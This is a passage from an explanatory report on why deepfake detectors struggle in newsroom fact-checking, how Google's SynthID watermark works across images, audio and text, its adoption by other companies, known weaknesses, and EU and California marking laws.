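| Georgia: recording that supposedly featured the president's voice | Loud music hid the traces that experts look for |
| India: supposed telephone call between a politician and an influencer | Overlapping voices interfered with detection |
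| Sudan: recording of a walkie-talkie conversation | The sound differed too much from the detectors' training data for a firm result |
| Ghana: recording of the president before an election | A detector produced a false positive, which a human expert noticed |
| Mexico: an original photograph and a deepfake | Public detectors disagreed, and one flagged the original, but the Force's experts reached a firm conclusion about the fake |

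Poor clip quality was the most common obstacle, and some experts declined cases because of it. Social media and messaging apps compress uploads, and each time someone shares a clip, it may lose more of the detail that a detector needs. Fact-checkers can look for the original file, but a clip that arrives through a chat group may have no traceable source.

Genuine items could be hard to prove authentic. When a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a real video of his own speech as a deepfake, the experts confirmed that it was authentic but found this difficult to demonstrate. A detector can point to signs of manipulation, but their absence may mean only that the forger was skilled. In such cases the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as another camera's footage of the same speech. When detectors disagreed about a photograph of a Ukrainian soldier balancing on his prosthetic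 legs, the Force's teams established that it was real by tracing related accounts and comparing similar pictures.

That method fails for a private telephone call, which leaves no other footage and no earlier copy to search for. Journalists then depend almost entirely on detectors, and these calls are among the hardest recordings for detectors to judge. The maker of a generator can sometimes help. ElevenLabs' own tool linked the false Biden call to the company, according to GIJN, and the call's creator later confirmed the link. But the tool recognises only ElevenLabs' output, so a negative result does not rule out other generators.

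Anlen and Wojciak give individual cases but no overall success rate. The Force also takes some of the most difficult items, so detectors probably do better on a newsroom's ordinary work. Still, the difficulties with quality, noise and unfamiliar languages are consistent with the poor results on *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* also found that open-source detectors improved significantly after fine-tuning on varied fakes in circulation, which suggests that more representative training data would solve part of the problem.

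Some of the Force's cases are now available for testing detectors. Roca, Postiglione and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics*, combined them with more than 50,000 synthetic items from Microsoft and Northwestern. They labelled the Force's cases "likely manipulated", "likely authentic" or, when experts could reach no conclusion, "inconsistent". A confident answer on an inconsistent item is a reason to doubt the detector. The team included few samples from each generator, partly so that companies would not train on them, but it could not prevent this, and it advised newsrooms choosing a detector not to rely on the collection. Microsoft, which would not disclose the accuracy of its own detector, Video Authenticator, last updated the collection in spring 2026.

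### Newsrooms without access

Detectors do worst where journalists have the least help. In a case from Sudan, the experts' tool could not process the local language. In one from Ghana, a politician's darker skin and heavy video compression hindered the analysis. The experts noted that popular detectors are trained largely on white faces, which makes them more likely to label videos of other people as fake. Such a false positive can discredit genuine evidence of abuse. Some detectors compare a clip with verified recordings of the same person, but the Force could not use this method for a local journalist in Venezuela because there was too little public footage.

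Eligibility rules add to the gap. GODDS requires a newsroom email address, which freelancers and many small outlets may not have. Its users in 2025 came from countries including Bangladesh, Colombia, Turkey and the United States, but none were in Africa, where several of the Force's cases originated. Leibowicz and colleagues warned in 2021 that restricting detectors might work in rich countries while leaving poorer ones with almost nothing, unless someone paid for vetting organisations and forensic services in those countries. They also considered the counterargument that unequal access is better than detectors that are useless everywhere. That argument supports restricting access, but not in ways that happen to favour large Western outlets. A gatekeeper can instead favour those with the fewest alternatives, as the Force's priorities show.

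Cost excludes others. Fact-checkers told anlen and Wojciak about tools that charge for each check, and researchers noticed that some free tools became expensive once they had many users. One voice detector required users to know the programming language Python. Five years after the 2021 proposals, two WITNESS employees wrote in *Do We Need a Right to Reality?* (Castellanos and Santos, 2026) that reliable detection was still "out of reach for those who need it most".

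### Training and other evidence

Even a newsroom with a good detector needs someone who can interpret its results. GIJN explains that a result such as "85% human" means little to a user who doesn't know what data the detector was trained on or when its makers last updated it. A detector that recognises generated pictures may miss a face swap, and one trained on politicians may fail on a little-known reporter. Fact-checkers often told anlen and Wojciak that they had trouble interpreting such scores. Some also stopped using a tool for good after it disappointed them, even though its makers might since have improved it.

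The meaning of a detector's result also depends on other evidence about the clip, including how common fakes are among similar items. Where fakes are rare, many of a detector's flags will be wrong. Where they are common, as they may be for a fact-checker covering a war, many of the items it passes as genuine will be fake. Gregory thought that AI-generated items might make up most of what fact-checkers handled in the Middle East conflicts of early 2026, according to WITNESS's *IFRC World Disasters Report 2026* (2026). If 80% of the items are synthetic and a detector is 90% accurate on both kinds, about three in ten of the items it passes as genuine will be fakes.

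A trained journalist can judge how likely a clip is to be fake by checking who posted it first, whether the weather and buildings match the claimed place, and whether other witnesses recorded the event. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) describes newsroom verification as combining these checks with detector scores and any provenance metadata. The Associated Press still relies on standard verification tools, reverse image searches and outside experts, its verification editor told Digiday. The BBC's verification team has about 60 reporters, which few publishers could afford.

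Stray and colleagues counted training, technical support and a way to refer difficult items to experts as parts of access, along with the detector. Training also stays useful for longer than a detector, which may fail on the next generator. Tracing a clip to its source works whichever program made the clip. It also works on old footage with a false caption, which a deepfake detector would correctly classify as genuine. For a small newsroom with little money, a course in these methods and contact details for an organisation like WITNESS are probably more useful than a subscription to a detector.

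## SynthID: one watermark shared by competing companies

Newsrooms use detectors that look for traces generators leave by accident. A developer can instead add a watermark to its generator's output, a signal that people cannot see or hear but that a matching tool can find. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced a watermarking system called SynthID in August 2023. By May 2026 OpenAI, Nvidia, ElevenLabs and the South Korean company Kakao had agreed to use it too, without having to give competitors access to their generators.

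### How SynthID marks an image

Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe two neural networks, an encoder that adds the mark and a decoder that finds it.

1. The generator finishes an image, and the encoder changes its pixels very slightly. The pattern depends on the picture, which makes it hard to copy the mark onto a different one.
2. The company gives the user only the marked version.
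3. When somebody checks the image later, the decoder scores how strongly it shows the mark.
4. Software compares this score with the scores of known marked and unmarked images, and can give no verdict if the result is unclear.
5. The decoder can also read a short hidden message, the payload, which can show which company or product the image came from.

Google trains the two networks to minimise the average, over many images and alterations, of

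ℓ(*g*(*τ*(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(*τ*(*x*)), −1), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*.

*x* is an image, *f* is the encoder, *g* is the decoder, *τ* is a random alteration such as cropping or compression, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises the decoder for missing a mark, and the second for finding one in an unmarked image. The condition keeps the visible difference *d* between the original and the marked image below a limit, *ε*. Raising the limit would make the mark better able to withstand alterations but easier to see.

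The encoder works on finished images from any generator, so Google can use one encoder for all its image models and offer the system to other companies. But people who run a generator from its weights can leave out the encoding step, as they could with Stable Diffusion's watermark.

### Video, audio and text

SynthID marks the pixels of every frame of a video (Google DeepMind, 2024). In audio, it alters the sound wave too slightly for people to hear. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining SynthID*, notes that Google's checker can find a mark in a ten-second stretch of a video's soundtrack and none in the pictures, which would help a journalist who suspects that someone has added a cloned voice to genuine footage.

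Text has no pixels to adjust, so SynthID changes how a language model picks its words. In a simplified version, a secret key and the preceding words give every possible next word a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin. The model draws two candidates in the usual way and keeps the one with the higher score. Anyone with the key can later add up the scores without having the model. An unmarked text of *n* words scores *n*/2 on average, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. If the two candidates always differ, a marked text scores 3*n*/4 on average, so the gap in standard deviations is

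(3*n*/4 − *n*/2) / (√*n*/2) = √*n*/2.

At 10 words the gap is 1.6 standard deviations, and about 5% of unmarked texts would score as high as a typical marked one. At 100 words the gap is 5, and fewer than one unmarked text in a million would score that high. SynthID runs several such rounds for each word, which strengthens the signal, but it can't add any signal where only one word fits.

Google tested its text watermark on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses. Rijo reports that users gave watermarked and unwatermarked responses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at about the same rates. Google published the code in October 2024, so other developers can use it with their own keys.

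### Watermarks, detectors and Content Credentials

Gowal and colleagues distinguish identifying an item's source, which a watermark can do, from judging whether the item is synthetic, which detectors try to do. They consider detectors less reliable and note that even a correct detector usually can't tell which system made an item. Provenance metadata can also identify the source. The main standard for this metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and companies call the resulting records Content Credentials.

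| | Detector | Watermark | Content Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it relies on | Traces of generation | A signal in the pixels, sound or words | A signed record attached to the file |
| What a positive result shows | The item is probably synthetic | A participating company's tool made or edited it | Who signed the file and what history they recorded |
| Common reason for failure | An unfamiliar generator | A generator that adds no mark | A screenshot or upload that removes the record |

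Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded C2PA in 2021, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*. Content Credentials can record much more than SynthID, whose version for partners carries 136 bits, or about 17 characters. They can also help show that a recording is genuine, which a watermark on synthetic media cannot do. Google's Pixel 10 phone attaches Content Credentials to photographs when it takes them, much as Jack Clark suggested in 2019 under the heading "Verified Human".

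### From a waitlist to a public website

Google widened access to the checker in steps. Kohli (2025), in *SynthID Detector*, announced a web portal on 20 May 2025 for early testers, with a waitlist for journalists, media professionals and researchers. The portal could highlight the parts of an item most likely to carry the watermark. Six months later, Kohli and Richardson (2025), in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, announced that anyone could upload an image to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI had made it. Google later extended the check to video and audio, and on 19 May 2026 it began offering the check in its search engine.

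The portal opened to everyone on 7 October 2026, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026). Access had been restricted for 505 days. The detection dilemma was a good reason to limit access, but once the Gemini app let the public check images, forgers had another way to test altered ones, so the waitlist protected much less in its last eleven months. The public portal requires users to log in, which should at least make it easier to limit repeated attempts.

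| Date | Items marked so far, according to Google |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Over 10 billion pieces of content |
| November 2025 | Over 20 billion pieces of content |
| May 2026 | Over 100 billion images and videos, and 60,000 years of audio |

These totals are not strictly comparable, because Gowal and colleagues count ten billion "images and video frames", and a short video has hundreds of frames. Free Press Journal's *Google Opens SynthID Detector To All* reports that by October 2026 Google was giving totals of 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio.

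In *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*, Richardson and Kohli (2026) report 50 million checks in the Gemini app, or one for every 2,000 marked images and videos. Most marks will therefore be useful only if platforms look for them automatically. Gowal and colleagues expect decoders to eventually check most of what people share online. Google has begun offering businesses a detection service for this purpose, starting with a group of trusted partners.

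### Sharing a mark instead of a model

OpenAI had experimented with its own marks, including one in Voice Engine's audio, before adopting SynthID. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026) announced on 19 May that images made with OpenAI's tools would carry both the SynthID watermark and Content Credentials. The same day, OpenAI previewed a public website that checks images for both signals. If it finds neither, it gives no definite answer, because an image can lose them. OpenAI extended the watermark and the website to audio on 31 July, and began expanding the work to text in the EU on 5 October.

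At first the companies shared a watermarking method but not a detector. Until October, Gemini recognised only Google's marks and OpenAI's website only OpenAI's, according to IBTimes Australia's *Google Launches SynthID Detector Worldwide*, so a fact-checker had to try each in turn. The portal launched in October covers Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and Google has promised to add Apple. ElevenLabs, which committed to SynthID in May, was not on the list, which is an important gap for anyone checking a suspected voice clone.

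Under the scheme Clark proposed in 2019, a single leak could have made a withheld generator public. A leaked SynthID encoder would let a forger put the mark on genuine photographs to discredit them, and a leaked decoder would let a forger secretly practise removing it. Either leak would be serious, but neither would give anyone a new way to make synthetic media. Each company can also decide independently when to release its generators.

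The damage from a leaked encoder would be harder to repair. Google can retrain the decoder at any time, but any new version must still recognise the marks already in billions of files. Gowal and colleagues also point out that partners who can see both the original and the marked version of an image have an advantage in attacking the system, so each new partner makes the scheme slightly less secure as well as more useful.

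A shared watermark also can't help anyone identify fakes from companies outside the scheme. Nvidia marks videos from its own models. In summer 2026, it also introduced a detector for broadcasters and news agencies that looks for traces of generation in any video. EBU Spotlight (2026) had mixed results with the demonstration version.

### How well the mark survives

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version for partners, on 10,000 ordinary photographs with 30 kinds of alteration. They set each watermark's detection threshold to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images on average. Of the other watermarks, Meta's Watermark Anything came closest to SynthID-O overall.

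| Alteration | Marks found, SynthID-O | Marks found, Watermark Anything |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| All types, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All types, greatest strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Cropping, rotation and similar, greatest strength | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Several alterations combined, greatest strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

Google ran these tests itself, and they cover changes that an ordinary user or platform might make, not deliberate attempts to remove the mark. The 0.1% false-positive rate was chosen for the comparison, not measured on the public checker. At that rate, a platform that scanned a billion unmarked images a day would wrongly flag a million of them.

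*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports an outside test of OpenAI's checker on 400 images. The checker did not find the mark in any of the non-AI images, but the test was too small to rule out a false-positive rate of nearly 1%. The checker found the mark in only 36 AI-generated images, mainly because OpenAI was still introducing the mark and most of the images did not have it.

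Gowal and colleagues concede that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. In April 2026 a developer claimed to have worked out SynthID's pattern by averaging many pure black images from Google's generator. Any pixel in those images that isn't black must belong to the mark. TechYes' *Google synthid ai watermarking system reverse engineered* (2026), a copy of an article from The Verge, shows an image from which he had removed enough of the mark to fool detectors. Google denied the claim. Six months earlier, Gowal and colleagues had written that a generator's developer can choose not to mark nearly uniform images, which would have blocked this approach.

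University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* describes UnMarker, a tool that destroys invisible watermarks without information about how they work. By May 2026 websites were also offering to remove SynthID marks, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. The sites' advertising is weak evidence that their methods work. Watermarks are probably easier to remove from text, because rewriting it with a model that doesn't add a watermark replaces many of the word choices that carry the signal.

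Forgers may be able to discredit a genuine photograph without breaking the watermark. Engadget's *Google's AI detection website is now available* points out that the portal doesn't distinguish between items that AI created and items that it only edited. Someone could ask Gemini to retouch an authentic picture, post the result and then use Google's checker to claim that the picture is fake. Journalists can guard against this by looking for an earlier copy. Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) acknowledged that very small edits, such as recolouring a flower in the background, may not be watermarked.

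### What fact-checkers found

The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes how the watermark helped to expose a widely shared hoax image of the US senator Mitch McConnell. People had passed the image around several platforms as a screenshot. The watermark survived the screenshot, which would have removed any Content Credentials.

EBU Spotlight found that Google's checker failed to detect the watermark in a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated image. Photographing a screen is as easy as taking a screenshot, but it changes the image much more. EBU Spotlight also reports that, because OpenAI has no video checker, researchers and journalists have tried testing screenshots from videos instead.

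Other problems came from the chatbot that delivers the result. The fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) reported in July that Gemini confused the results for different items in the same conversation. Google said on 16 July that it had fixed the fault, and the site's tests seemed to confirm this. Fact-checkers can avoid such errors by using the dedicated portal, which only looks for the watermark.

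SynthID's greatest limit is that many generators don't add it. Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal, and opened its own checker in summer 2026. EBU Spotlight cites a Reuters analysis in which this checker failed to recognise some of Meta's images after cropping. TikTok has a separate checker for content from its owner ByteDance's tools. The open-weight models behind most of the sexual deepfakes that Cui and colleagues studied are a harder problem, because their users can remove any marking step. A negative SynthID result is therefore almost no evidence that a picture is genuine, and even weaker evidence if the forger knew which generators to avoid.

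### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generators to mark their output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect it as artificial. Article 50 covers text, images, audio and video. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but it need not be visible. People who use AI to make deepfakes have a separate duty to tell the audience. MacroPolo Archive (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

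Article 50 also applies to free and open-source systems, which the act otherwise largely exempts. Developers of open-weight generators must therefore include marking, but this does not stop users from switching it off.

The EU rules led companies to watermark text, which most had avoided. Information Age reports that OpenAI had built a text watermark years earlier but held it back because people could get around it. Anthropic now uses a version of SynthID for text from Claude models launched since 2 August. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg says users cannot turn it off, and InfoQ (2026) says the watermark does not identify the customer. The EU's code of practice exempts very short text, which has too few words for a statistical watermark to work.

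About 190 companies have committed to the framework. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, warned that overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse the public. The concern is reasonable for visible labels but much weaker for hidden marks.

California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, also requires companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and to offer the public a free tool that can find it. They may restrict access to the tool only to deal with demonstrable security risks, so a company could not easily reserve its only checker for journalists, as Google did with its portal in 2025. The amended law applies from 2 August 2026, which may help explain why several companies opened public checkers that summer. From 2027 it requires large platforms to tell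 users when a file carries provenance data that meets recognised standards.
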